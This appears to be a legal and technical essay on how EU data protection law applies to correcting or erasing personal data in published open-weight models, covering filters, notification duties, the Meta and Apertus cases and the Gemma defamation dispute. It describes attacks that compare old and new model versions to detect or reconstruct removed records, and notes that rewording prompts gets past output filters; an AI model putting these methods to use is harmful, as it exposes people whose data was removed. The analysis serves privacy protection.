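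Filters are quick and inexpensive to add, but they don't guarantee that the information stays hidden. A user may still get it in another language or as an indirect description, and a filter strict enough to prevent that will also block harmless answers, perhaps about other people with the same name. Cooper and colleagues consider suppression necessarily imperfect for similar reasons. But a filter may be enough for someone who mainly wants a popular chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood.

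Users of a hosted model cannot remove its filter. But the filter is not part of the weights file, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it and may never know it existed. A developer can offer a filter for download, as the Swiss developers of the open-weight model Apertus promised to do, but each holder has to install it and keep it up to date.

More elaborate software that runs alongside the model has the same weakness. Tiwary and colleagues improved all eleven unlearning methods they tested with a system that drafts answers using the original model and rejects drafts that depend on removed data. A hosted service can run this system without users noticing. A developer that published the system would also have to publish the original model, including the data the system was supposed to remove.

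### What two published versions reveal

If a developer removes one person's data and changes nothing else, the difference between the old and new models comes from that person's data. Someone who has both versions and suspects whose record was removed can check whether the model's behaviour changed more on that record than on others. A match shows that the person's data were in the training set and that someone wanted them removed. If the model was trained on a psychiatric clinic's records, that is a serious disclosure in itself.

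Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how well an attacker could identify records removed from small image classifiers. They removed the data exactly, so the new model was the one that retraining would have produced. With the new model alone, an attacker did no better than chance. With both the old and new models, the AUC was 0.953 when 250 records were removed in a batch and 0.9998 when only one was removed. Across other data sets and models, batches of 250 gave AUCs from 0.89 to 0.98. Batching helps a little, but even at an AUC of 0.89, the attack scores a removed record above a comparison record about nine times in ten.

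AUC can overstate how well the attack picks unknown people out of a crowd. At a setting that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other records, the attack identified between 11% and 36% of the removed ones. If only one candidate in a thousand had asked for removal, roughly 10% to 26% of the flags would be correct. The danger is greater for someone the attacker already suspects of having asked for removal, such as a former partner or an employee in a dispute. The researchers tested no language models, and they chose classifiers that fitted their training data too closely, which makes leaks larger.

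In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested language models, and recovered removed text as well as detecting it. They fine-tuned two models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. Given the first half of a removed document, they tried to reproduce the rest exactly. For Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, they succeeded in 10.1% of cases using only the old version and 22.4% using both versions. For Llama2-7B, which had already memorised more, the success rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%.

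The new versions alone revealed only 0.4% and 1.3% of the removed documents. Publishing a corrected version therefore protects a person well against people who have only that version, but leaves them more exposed to people who kept the old one. Which effect matters more depends on how many people will download the model from now on and whether anyone with the old copy is interested in that person. Someone asking for removal can't easily judge this, so a developer ought to explain it before acting on the request.

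Unlearning may also reduce privacy for people who did not request it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that having both the original and unlearned versions of a model makes it easier to identify people whose data remain in the training set. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that many of the records remaining in an image model's training data were more exposed after unlearning than before.

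The operator of a hosted model can switch off the old version, so that only people who saved its earlier responses can compare it with the new one. The operator can also show users answers without the underlying probabilities, which reduced the attack by Bhattacharjee and colleagues to near chance on one data set, though not on another. An open-weight developer has neither defence, because holders keep the old file and can read every probability from both versions.

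Adding random noise during removal could hide who asked for it but would somewhat reduce the model's quality, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test whether it would defeat this attack. Developers could instead keep personal data out of the model. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymising training data aggressively. Brännvall and colleagues add noise during training for the records most at risk, and cut the risk of membership inference at least tenfold in an image classifier without losing accuracy. Both methods have to be applied before publication.

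## Must a developer pursue the copies already downloaded?

The GDPR does not require a developer to retrieve copies of a model that other people have downloaded. However, a controller that corrects or erases personal data must tell certain other people, so that they can do the same, as far as is feasible at a reasonable cost. For a published model, the effect of this requirement depends on whether the developer can find the people who hold copies and whether they have duties of their own. These duties arise only if the weights contain personal data.

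### Two duties to inform

Under Article 19, a controller that has corrected or erased personal data must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, a hospital that corrects a patient's blood group must tell the laboratory to which it sent the wrong one. A recipient can be a private individual as well as an organisation. If the person the data concern asks who the recipients are, the controller must tell them.

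Article 17(2) applies when a controller must erase data that it has made public. The controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants them to delete their copies and any links. This duty does not cover correction, so someone who wants holders to be told about a false statement has to rely on Article 19.

Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, conclude that a developer that has published its model has no comparable duty to pass on corrections. That seems too generous to developers. Article 19 has no exception for published data, and the GDPR's definition of processing counts making data available as disclosure. On that reading, everyone who downloads the weights from the developer is a recipient. The developer can plead disproportionate effort for the thousands of recipients it can't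 identify, but not for the companies it knows have downloaded the weights.

Both duties begin only once the developer has accepted that it must act. Article 17(2) applies to a controller that must erase the data, and Article 19 to changes the controller has already made. A developer that refuses a request because retraining would cost too much, or because it can't identify the person in the model, has nothing to pass on. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that the identification excuse could become a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret it too broadly.

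Output filters cause a similar problem. A filter leaves the data in the weights, so a developer that responds to a complaint by adding one has arguably erased nothing and need not tell anyone. Yet the people who hold other copies most need to know, because their copies run without the filter.

### The Belgian telephone directories

The EU's Court of Justice considered how far these duties extend in its *Proximus* ruling of October 2022 (case C-129/21). Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories using subscribers' details from other phone companies, and passed those details on to other directories. A customer of Telenet, one of those phone companies, asked Proximus to leave their details out. Proximus did so, but Telenet's next routine update contained the details again and Proximus's system published them automatically. Belgium's data protection authority fined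 Proximus 20,000 euros, and Proximus appealed.

The Court treated the customer's request as one for erasure. It held that a regulator may require a directory publisher to pass on the withdrawal of consent to both the company that supplied the details and the directories that received them. A regulator may also order the publisher to take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform search engines. The Court noted that few search engines operated in Belgium and that Google had at least 90% of the market.

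The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning suggests what a regulator could expect of a developer. A popular model has far more holders than Belgium has search engines, but most holders get the model through a small number of hubs, hosting companies and well-known republishers. Notifying these would take little effort and would reach many users indirectly. A regulator could probably require the developer to notify these intermediaries, but not to look for every laptop with a copy.

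If several controllers rely on the same consent, the ruling also lets the person withdraw it by telling any one of them. This is less useful against AI developers, who usually rely on legitimate interest instead. A company that has downloaded the model may have different reasons from the developer's for rejecting an objection, so the person may have to object to each holder separately.

Deleted data can also return in AI development, as the details did with Telenet's update. If a developer deletes a web page from its training data and crawls the web again a year later, the page will return unless the developer has kept a record of the objection. The CNIL encourages developers to find ways of respecting objections before they collect data, and mentions "rejection lists" as a possible model.

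### How the duties change with the way a developer supplies its model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has only one place to update, as Graßhoff and colleagues point out, and need not send the new version to anyone.

A developer that supplies the weights only to selected customers has to inform each of them under Article 19. It has contracts with them and knows how to contact them. Graßhoff and colleagues think this burden may be acceptable, although they worry about the network traffic of sending new files of many gigabytes. This worry seems exaggerated, since the customers received the original file in the same way and hubs already handle billions of model downloads a year.

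If the developer publishes the weights, Article 17(2) applies to erasure, but Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has a copy. They point out that Meta's Llama models have had more than a billion downloads. There are far fewer holders than downloads, but even with only one holder per thousand downloads, Meta would have a million people to inform.

People who hold copies also build new models from them, which Graßhoff and colleagues call "models in the dark" when nobody can readily trace them. Someone might, for instance, fine-tune Llama to summarise text and sell the result to an email service. The service's users may not know that it uses Llama, and Meta may not know that the service exists. Companies in such a chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

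A person who discovers her data in the email service's summaries will probably complain to the email service. If it removes the data from its own copy, the data remain in the summarising model, in Llama and in everything else that people have built from those models. If she complains to Meta instead and Meta corrects Llama, the summarising model does not change. She would have to reach every controller in the chain, and she cannot see who they are.

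Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as in ordinary software, but acknowledge that developers could do little to enforce it. They also suggest that a company further down the chain could sometimes make the change more effectively than the original developer, if the companies had a standard way of coordinating. That makes sense for filters, because the email service controls what its users see, but less sense for retraining, because the service does not have Llama's training data.

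### What the CNIL advises developers to do about old versions

The CNIL goes further than the wording of Articles 17(2) and 19, which require only that a controller inform others. After retraining a model, the controller will have to give its users the updated version. If necessary, it should require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. It should also encourage people who have earlier versions to delete or replace them. The CNIL considers it good practice to announce updates in the model's documentation or on the developer's website, where people who have made requests can see how the developer has handled them.

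A contract works well when the developer supplies a few customers directly. Some open-weight licences also ask users to keep up with new versions, but permissive licences, such as the one Microsoft chose for VibeVoice, do not. To enforce such a term, the developer must first find the holders who ignore it.

For training datasets, the CNIL recommends that controllers share data through a programming interface where possible, especially where the risks are high, or at least log downloads. It also suggests that dataset licences should oblige re-users to act on objections, corrections and erasures. Developers could use the same methods for weights. But sharing a model only through an interface would mean hosting it, which defeats the purpose of publishing it. Logging would be easier, and a hub that asks users to sign in before downloading could give the developer a list of addresses.

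A developer that keeps no record of who downloaded its model can say that informing them is impossible. If regulators accept this without asking why it kept no record, the developers that keep the poorest records will have the fewest duties. But a download log is also a collection of personal data, and it doesn't include anyone who got the model from a mirror or a friend.

### One request and three copies

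Suppose a developer has published a model that gives Mia Müller's home address when prompted with her name. She moved there after leaving a violent partner, and an old web page about a local club listed the address. A travel company has fine-tuned the model to answer its customers' questions. Jonas, an amateur programmer, runs a compressed copy on his laptop. Mia writes to the developer, objects to its use of her data and demands erasure. The developer accepts that her safety outweighs its reasons for keeping the address.

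The developer removes the page from its training data, retrains the model, publishes the new version and takes down the old one. It then has to tell the recipients it knows, such as cloud companies that host the model under contract. To reach the others, reasonable steps would probably include a notice on the model's page, a message to the hub and letters to the makers of the most popular derivatives. If Mia asks who received the model, the developer must name the recipients it can identify. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that a person who requests access to her data is normally entitled to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "business customers".

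If the developer names Mia in its notice, strangers learn whose address to look for in the old version. If it says only that the new version omits some personal data, the travel company cannot check its own copy for her address or block it. The developer could, ideally after asking Mia, give her name to a few companies that have agreed to keep it confidential, and publish a general notice for everyone else. Article 17(2) was presumably written for cases such as a deleted web page, where the recipients need the name to find the right copy.

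The travel company is a controller for its own copy, provided the copy is not anonymous. It hears from the developer only if it registered, or if it published its derivative and named the parent model. Once it knows about the request, it has little reason to keep a private address that is irrelevant to its business. It can't retrain the original model, but it can switch to the new version and repeat its fine-tuning, or filter the chatbot's answers. Its customers can't switch the filter off, because they never have the weights, but some may get round it by rewording their questions. The CNIL accepts only filters that nobody can circumvent, so the company would have to show that its filter withstands such attempts. If the company has passed its version on to a chain of hotels, it must inform the chain of the request.

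If the company never hears about the request, Mia's quickest remedy is to write to it herself. She would have to know that its chatbot runs on this model, and companies don't usually advertise which model they use.

Jonas has no duties to Mia under the GDPR while he keeps the model at home for his own use, because the exemption for household activity applies. He need not install the new version or delete the old one. Article 17(2) doesn't require the developer to tell him about the request, because it requires notice only to other controllers. Article 19 might require the developer to tell him, since a private individual can be a recipient, but Jonas would be free to ignore the message.

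The Court of Justice interprets the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a Swedish church volunteer who published details about colleagues on a website was not engaged in a household activity, because anyone on the internet could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it took the same view of a home security camera that also filmed the street. Jonas would lose the exemption if he uploaded his compressed copy to a hub, and he would probably lose it if he let strangers use the copy through a website. He would then be a controller with his own duties to Mia.

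Most copies on private laptops pose little danger to Mia, because their owners have never heard of her. The exception is her former partner, who could download an old version from a mirror and ask it where she lives. Stalking laws would apply to what he did next, but data protection law gives Mia no reliable way to get the address off his computer beforehand. The GDPR's household exemption does not protect the developer, because under the preamble the law still applies to controllers that provide the means for household processing. So Mia can still hold the developer to account for publishing a model that contained her address, even though the developer can't undo the publication.

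### The dispute over Meta's Llama

If a developer can't undo publication, there is a case for asking before training whether it may use the data at all. The privacy group noyb made this argument against Meta in May 2025, after Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on legitimate interest and let users object. When noyb announced a cease-and-desist letter, it said that Meta would probably be unable to honour the rights to erasure, correction and access once the data were in an AI system. It added that Meta published models such as Llama for anyone to download, and "can hardly call back or update a model once it is published".

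The legal argument is that a controller can't rely on legitimate interest to process data if it fails to meet its other duties under the GDPR. In a letter to Meta on 22 May, the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) wrote that reliance on legitimate interest seemed impossible because, among other reasons, Meta seemed unable to comply with Articles 15 to 19 and 21, which include the duty to notify recipients. *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), describes training data as irrevocably embedded in a model and says this may conflict with the right to erasure.

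Llama 4, the newest version at the time, came out in April 2025, before Meta was due to start training on European posts. So noyb's point about recall concerned models that Meta might train on those posts and publish later. It was a reason to stop the training before it began, because the remedy would be much weaker afterwards.

The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has put the judgment online, brought the first case to reach a court, asking the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction against the training. Meta replied that no less intrusive method would adapt its AI to regional customs equally well, and that its safeguards reduced the effect on users enough to make the processing lawful. Those safeguards included the right to object, the option of making posts private, and steps to remove identifying details from the data. Freshfields (2025), a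 law firm that considers the ruling convincing, says Meta developed the safeguards with the Irish regulator and others after postponing its original plan by about a year.

The court dismissed the application on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta's interest was legitimate and that the training was necessary for it. In weighing users' interests, it emphasised that the posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training on them would not usually expose people to new social or professional harm. It found that people who had posted since 26 June 2024 should have expected the training, because Meta had announced its original plan by then. It did not think that people who posted earlier could have expected this, but they could object or make their posts private.

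The court accepted that a model may retain personal data and that this risk is more serious because an unforeseeable number of people will use the model. It also accepted that Meta could later delete data from the AI only to a limited extent, which clearly called a central right into question. Meta told the hearing that it would not use such data in later rounds of training, so the information would gradually fade. The consumer association did not effectively dispute this, and the court concluded that the danger of irreversible harm was at least reduced.

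Meta's reply may be reasonable for a hosted model, which Meta can replace, but a downloaded file does not change. Anyone who kept a published model containing those posts could extract the same data from it ten years later, even if Meta left the posts out of later models.

The court made a similar assumption about the GDPR's other requirements, such as accuracy. The consumer association had not focused on these, and the court said that a company could often still comply with them while operating the AI. Meta can do that for its own chatbot, but not for a copy run by someone else.

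Irreversibility matters most to people who cannot object beforehand. The court acknowledged that when a user posts about someone else, only the user who posted it can keep the post out of the training data, and that schools, clubs and other institutions could not object at all. A child in a sports club's public photograph therefore depends on removal after training, which the court considered only partly possible. For information classed as sensitive, such as health data, about someone other than the user, the court held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing would take effect only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. The court based this on an analogy with search engines, but a search engine can remove a result for all its users at once, which a developer cannot do for weights it has published.

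The ruling does not settle whether Meta could lawfully publish a model trained on these posts. The court said that only the training and its consequences mattered to its decision, and that people could take separate action over harm from the AI's later use. If the weights contain personal data, publishing them is a further act of processing and needs its own justification. A court could accept legitimate interest as a basis for training and still reject it for publication because the developer could not withdraw the data afterwards.

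The ruling is also weaker authority than a judgment after a full trial. The court examined the case only summarily, requiring Meta to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not, and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, did not prohibit the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were working.

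Nobody could appeal against the Cologne decision, the news agency dpa-AFX reported, but the consumer association would consider a full action, which the judges said might require a reference to the Court of Justice on sensitive data. noyb was considering an EU-wide injunction, and said that if it won, Meta would have to delete any illegally trained system. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected another urgent application against the training, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because it saw no urgency. If the European Parliament accepts the member states' proposed Article 88 bis, which would confirm legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI, noyb will find it harder to argue that Meta needed consent. The argument about recall would remain available, because the article would still require safeguards and a right to object.

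## How have developers tried to send corrections to people who already hold a copy?

A developer that can't recall its weights can still plan how to send corrections to the people who have them. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a Swiss language model, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training data and the code that prepared it, which few developers do. They had planned how to send corrections before the release. They first promised a filter that users would install, but within a year they were offering new weights instead.

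### The promised filter

The first plan was part of the *Apertus* use policy of 1 September 2025, which is reproduced in the description of an ungated copy of the model. The universities would regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests they had received. They strongly advised users to download the file every six months and apply it as an output filter.

A hash function converts text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the text from the string. To make the filter, the developer would hash each item that someone wanted removed, such as "Mia Müller, Lindenweg 4", and publish only the strings. A holder's software would then hash every short run of words in the model's answers and block any that matched. A 500-word answer contains just under 5,000 runs of up to ten words, which a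 laptop can hash almost instantly.

Hashing makes it easier to tell other holders about Mia's request without naming her. A company could use a file of hashes to block her address, but nobody could read the address in the file.

People can still test guesses. If the file contained a hash of her name, her former partner could hash "Mia Müller", find the match and conclude that the old weights were worth searching. Phone numbers are even less secure. Switzerland has fewer than 100 million possible mobile numbers, so a laptop could hash them all within minutes and pick out every one on the list. A deliberately slow hash function would slow such guessing, but it would also slow the filter for everyone who used it.

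A hash filter catches only exact matches, because changing one character changes the whole hash. A filter that blocks "Mia Müller" lets through "Mia Mueller" unless the software first converts both to the same spelling. Software can handle spelling variants this way, but not every translation or paraphrase. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) examined a filter meant to stop GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, from reproducing training text word for word. Prompts that led Copilot to write in a different style easily got round the filter. Copilot also produced close copies when the prompt was a passage that appeared many times in a large public dataset.

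The filter would also have done little to correct false claims. If Apertus falsely linked a man to a fraud, the filter could block one wording of the claim but could not supply the true account.

### New weights twice a year

In late July 2026, nearly eleven months after the release of version 1.0 of Swiss AI's *Apertus*, the developers still advised users on its page to download an output filter every six months, but also stated there that no filter was available. They may have received no requests that called for one.

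The developers, who publish as Swiss AI, had released Apertus 1.5 that month, also without a filter. They now aim to handle deletion requests by updating the filters in their data pipeline and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They strongly advise users to switch to the new weights every six months.

If the new weights really lack the person's data, they protect that person better than a filter does, because a holder has no filter to install or switch off. But holders have to replace their files, and those who have built on the old version may be reluctant to do so. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, researchers there have used Apertus as a starting point for medical models, and the Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents.

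The universities could write to users like these individually, but they can't write to everyone. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that the team cannot track its use completely.

People who use Apertus through a hosting service depend on that service to update. Public AI, the model's official international deployer, announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that it had version 1.5 running on the day of its release. The developers left version 1.0 online, and people downloaded its larger model 528 times in the month to late July.

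### How much of Apertus 1.5 is new

Whether new weights remove someone's data depends on how the developer made them. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing to train the finished weights of version 1.0 on a mixture of text, images and audio.

| Model | Seen by version 1.0 | Added for 1.5 | Text-only part of the addition | New data as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
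| 8 billion parameters | 15 | 4 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 70 billion parameters | 15 | 2 | 1.1 | 12% |

The larger model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, of which 2 trillion, or about 12%, are new. New text-only data make up only 6.5% of the total. The smaller model was trained on proportionally more new data. In October 2026, Swiss AI's Hugging Face page showed about 699,000 downloads of the smaller version 1.5 model and about 8,000 of the larger one.

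These figures don't measure what the model has forgotten, so what follows about erasure is an inference. Suppose version 1.0 learned Mia's address from a web page in its first 15 trillion tokens. Leaving that page out of the next 2 trillion does not undo this, because version 1.5 started from weights that already reflected the page. Apertus 1.5 therefore doesn't meet the standard computer scientists use for removal, which is equivalence to a model trained without her data.

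Her address might fade with further training, as Meta told the Cologne court that users' data would. A detail that appeared on one page seems more likely to fade than general knowledge, which the new data keep repeating. But Xu and colleagues were trying to prevent forgetting. They treated preserving the model's command of language as a primary constraint, because adding images and audio can damage it. The smaller model lost about two points on general text tests when they first added images and audio, and recovered during the next stage of training. Those tests measure general ability, so the recovery doesn't show whether an address survived.

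The new data may also be no cleaner than the old. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, reports that the developers used the same filter for personal information as in version 1.0. They also kept the same version and filtering of any dataset that both releases used. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to handle deletion requests by updating the filters. The institute may have removed particular people's data in a separate step, but the summary does not mention one.

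The developers also exclude websites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, and they delete older copies of those sites from the training data. Their list of such sites dates from January 2025, so a site that opted out later would presumably remain in the data. Only a website's owner can opt out, so Mia could not have used this to keep a club's old page about her out of the training data.

A model trained from scratch could leave out her data. Jaggi said the team planned two releases a year, first an improved version of the existing model and then, towards the end of 2026, a completely new one. Xu and colleagues halved the planned training of the larger version 1.5 model to free resources for the next project. If the team keeps to this pattern and removes the data behind every accepted request before training each new model, it would publish weights trained without that data about once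 a year.

Because the training data are public, anyone can check them for a page about themselves without asking the developer. Someone with a copy of the model and enough computing power could remove the page and retrain, although the developers used 4,096 specialised chips to train version 1.0. But Mia's former partner can also search the data for her name, without having to extract anything from the model.

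### A precaution that stays in the weights

The developers took another precaution during training, which nobody can detach from the finished file. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used a variation called the goldfish loss, which skips some of those predictions. The quantity that training reduces is

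L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here P is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ after seeing the earlier ones. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training skips about one token in 50, chosen by a hash of the 50 preceding tokens, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. The model never learns to fill those gaps from that passage, so it tends to go wrong when reciting a long text. In experiments, this suppressed word-for-word memorisation without making the model noticeably worse.

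The method works better for newspaper articles than for personal data. An address may take up only 15 tokens, and if training skips 2% of tokens at random, the chance that it skips none of the 15 is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. The institute describes the goldfish loss as preventing memorisation of sequences longer than 50 tokens. If an address appears on several pages with different text before it, the skipped tokens will fall in different places, and the model may learn the whole address.

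### Terms that some holders never accept

Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from its official page must first log in, accept the use policy and share an email address and username. This gives the developers a list of recipients, which most open-weight developers lack. According to Xu and colleagues, the Apertus developers can use it to send updates to deployers.

In September 2025 a Hugging Face user published a copy of the smaller version 1.0 model without these conditions, objecting to a "privacy-violating gating mechanism". The objection has some force, because the developers were collecting downloaders' personal data to protect other people's. The copy's description included the use policy, but visitors did not have to accept it, and the universities did not receive their addresses. The copy was downloaded only 29 times in a month, but any popular model can be copied this way, and people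 who download such copies would not receive an email about a correction.

Apache 2.0 allows anyone to redistribute *Apertus*, but the model's use policy adds duties that the licence lacks. For example, users must cover the universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, one commenter argued that someone who receives a redistributed copy need not accept the use policy, even if the person who shared it remains bound. This reading fits the licence, which gives each recipient permission directly.

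Even people who accepted the policy had no duty to install the filter, because the universities only advised it. The policy does make each user an independent controller of any personal data involved, but this adds little for a company in the EU, because a use policy does not determine who is a controller under the GDPR.

### Making updates a condition of use

Some developers have put updating in the licence instead of only advising it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its partners published in August 2022, came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. A Stable Diffusion user who ignores a new release might therefore break an obligation that an Apertus user doesn't have. But the clause doesn't define reasonable efforts, so a studio that has fine-tuned the old version could argue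 that repeating the work is unreasonable.

BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, wrote stricter terms for The Stack, a large source code dataset it first published in 2022. Programmers could check whether the dataset contained their code and ask for its removal. To get access, users had to agree to update their copies to the latest usable version, and BigCode promised to email them when that version changed. Anyone who shared the dataset had to pass on the same terms. On paper, this would prevent what happened with Apertus, where someone could pass on the model without the conditions.

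Updating a dataset is also easier than updating a model. When BigCode deletes one programmer's files, the rest of The Stack stays the same, so a user loses little by switching to the new version, whereas retrained weights may behave differently on every task. But anyone can compare two versions of a dataset and see exactly which files were removed, while comparing two sets of weights gives only statistical clues. Updating the dataset also does not change a model already trained on an old version.

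A developer must also be able to tell whether users comply. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes a generator for licences that restrict how people may use a model. The generator gives each licence a unique identifier and a permanent record, to help people find out which terms apply to a given model. To enforce an update clause, a developer would also need to know who is running the model and which version they have.

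### Tracing derivatives with Genmod

In November 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, released Genmod, a tool that finds the models people have made from a given one. With the August 2026 version, the CNIL began rebuilding the tool's database automatically every week, and a search through all generations of derived models now takes about 20 seconds.

Genmod draws on public information about the models and datasets on Hugging Face. CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* lists adapters as a kind of derivative, alongside fine-tuned, compressed and merged models. An adapter is usually a small file of adjustments that a user loads together with the original weights. The file may contain nothing about Mia, but its users need the version of the model it was made for, so they have a reason to keep the old weights.

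If a model has memorised Mia's address, someone can enter that model in Genmod and get a list of descendants that may have retained it. The list shows which descendants people download most, so she or the developer can begin with those. Someone has to test a descendant to find out whether it has kept the address.

Genmod could also help with correction. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, ask how to find the models that may contain a person's data when a training dataset contains errors. Since the project covers datasets as well as models, a search could in principle start from the faulty dataset. This would work only if developers name their training data, which the Apertus team does but most others do not.

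The tool can only cover what is on Hugging Face, so it can't find the travel company's private fine-tuned model, the compressed copy on Jonas's laptop or a derivative on another platform such as ModelScope. A derivative is also likely to be missing from the family tree if its maker doesn't name the parent model. A company that runs the original unchanged and publishes nothing is likely to be missing too, although its customers may be the people most likely to see Mia's address.

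When Genmod does find a derivative, it may identify the publisher only by username, because its database records the name or pseudonym under which each person published a model. Berkouk and Charles treat these names as personal data and told uploaders that they could object to the CNIL's use of them. Someone who had published a derivative containing Mia's address could therefore ask the CNIL to leave them out of the tool she would use to find it.

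## What can a person do when an open-weight model says false things about them?

The Apertus team's plan for deletion requests depends on finding the data and leaving it out of training. But a model can invent claims about a person that appear nowhere in its training data. Google faced this problem in 2025, when a US senator complained about a model whose weights it had already published.

### Marsha Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

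At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a Google vice-president that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented a story about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. In the story, Starbuck was accused of child rape and Blackburn had publicly defended him. The vice-president replied that "hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up, were a known issue that Google was working to reduce.

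In a letter to Google's chief executive the next day, Blackburn (2025) described a second false answer from Gemma. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma described a state trooper's allegations during a 1987 campaign and gave links to news articles. Blackburn's campaign was in 1998, there was no such trooper, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She asked Google to explain the answer, remove the material from Gemma and prevent similar answers.

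On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google explained that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use Google had never intended. Other software could still use Gemma through Google's servers. Google did not announce any change to the weights.

In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) rejected Google's reply. She wrote that removing Gemma from AI Studio had not contained it, because developers had already put the weights into hundreds of applications on platforms Google did not control. She added that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and told Google to shut its models down until it could control them.

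Castro, one of Google's defenders, reports in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* that only the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, gave the false answer. The same model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. This is good evidence against Blackburn's charge of political bias, but it does not address her complaint that the model was still in circulation. Shutting down Google's own services would not have affected the copies that other people held.

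### The weights stayed available

The weights of the model that gave the false answer remained available for download. In July 2026, nine months after the first letter, Google's *gemma-3-1b-it* page on Hugging Face still had instructions for downloading and running the model. One user reported there that it ran well on phones without a server connection.

Many people had copies before Blackburn complained. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* showed 861,675 downloads of the one-billion-parameter model in a month, along with 55 fine-tuned versions and 59 compressed ones. Downloads also continued through LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, whose *gemma-3-1b* page showed 55,200 downloads in December 2025 and 71,200 by March 2026.

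Removing Gemma from AI Studio may still have helped Blackburn. It stopped people without technical skills from using the model on a Google website, and those people may have been the most likely to believe its answers.

### Starbuck v. Google

Blackburn's letters had no legal force, but Starbuck had already sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI systems between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

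Starbuck is seeking at least $15 million from Google, Carrier Management (2025) reported. He also wants an injunction requiring Google to remove the false statements, according to *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google*, a statement by his lawyers at Dhillon Law Group.

In November Google asked the court to dismiss the case, blaming Starbuck's "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" (Dataconomy, *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case*, 2025). Google had given a similar reason for removing Gemma from AI Studio. If courts accept this defence, a company could avoid liability by describing its open-weight model as a developer tool, even though developers use such models to build products for the public.

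In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge, Adams (2026), refused on 24 July to dismiss any part of the case. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams found it possible that other people had received the statements, and held that Starbuck's account of his distress was enough to claim harm.

As a public figure, Starbuck must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he complained publicly in 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him in July and August 2025. Adams accepted that these warnings could help show malice if Google could have corrected the problem and chose not to.

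Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. He says that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, but both that figure and the claim that Google had deliberately biased its AI against people like him came from the AI itself. Adams would not rule out either at this stage. However, a language model has no record of what it has told other users unless its operator provides one, so the figure may also be made up.

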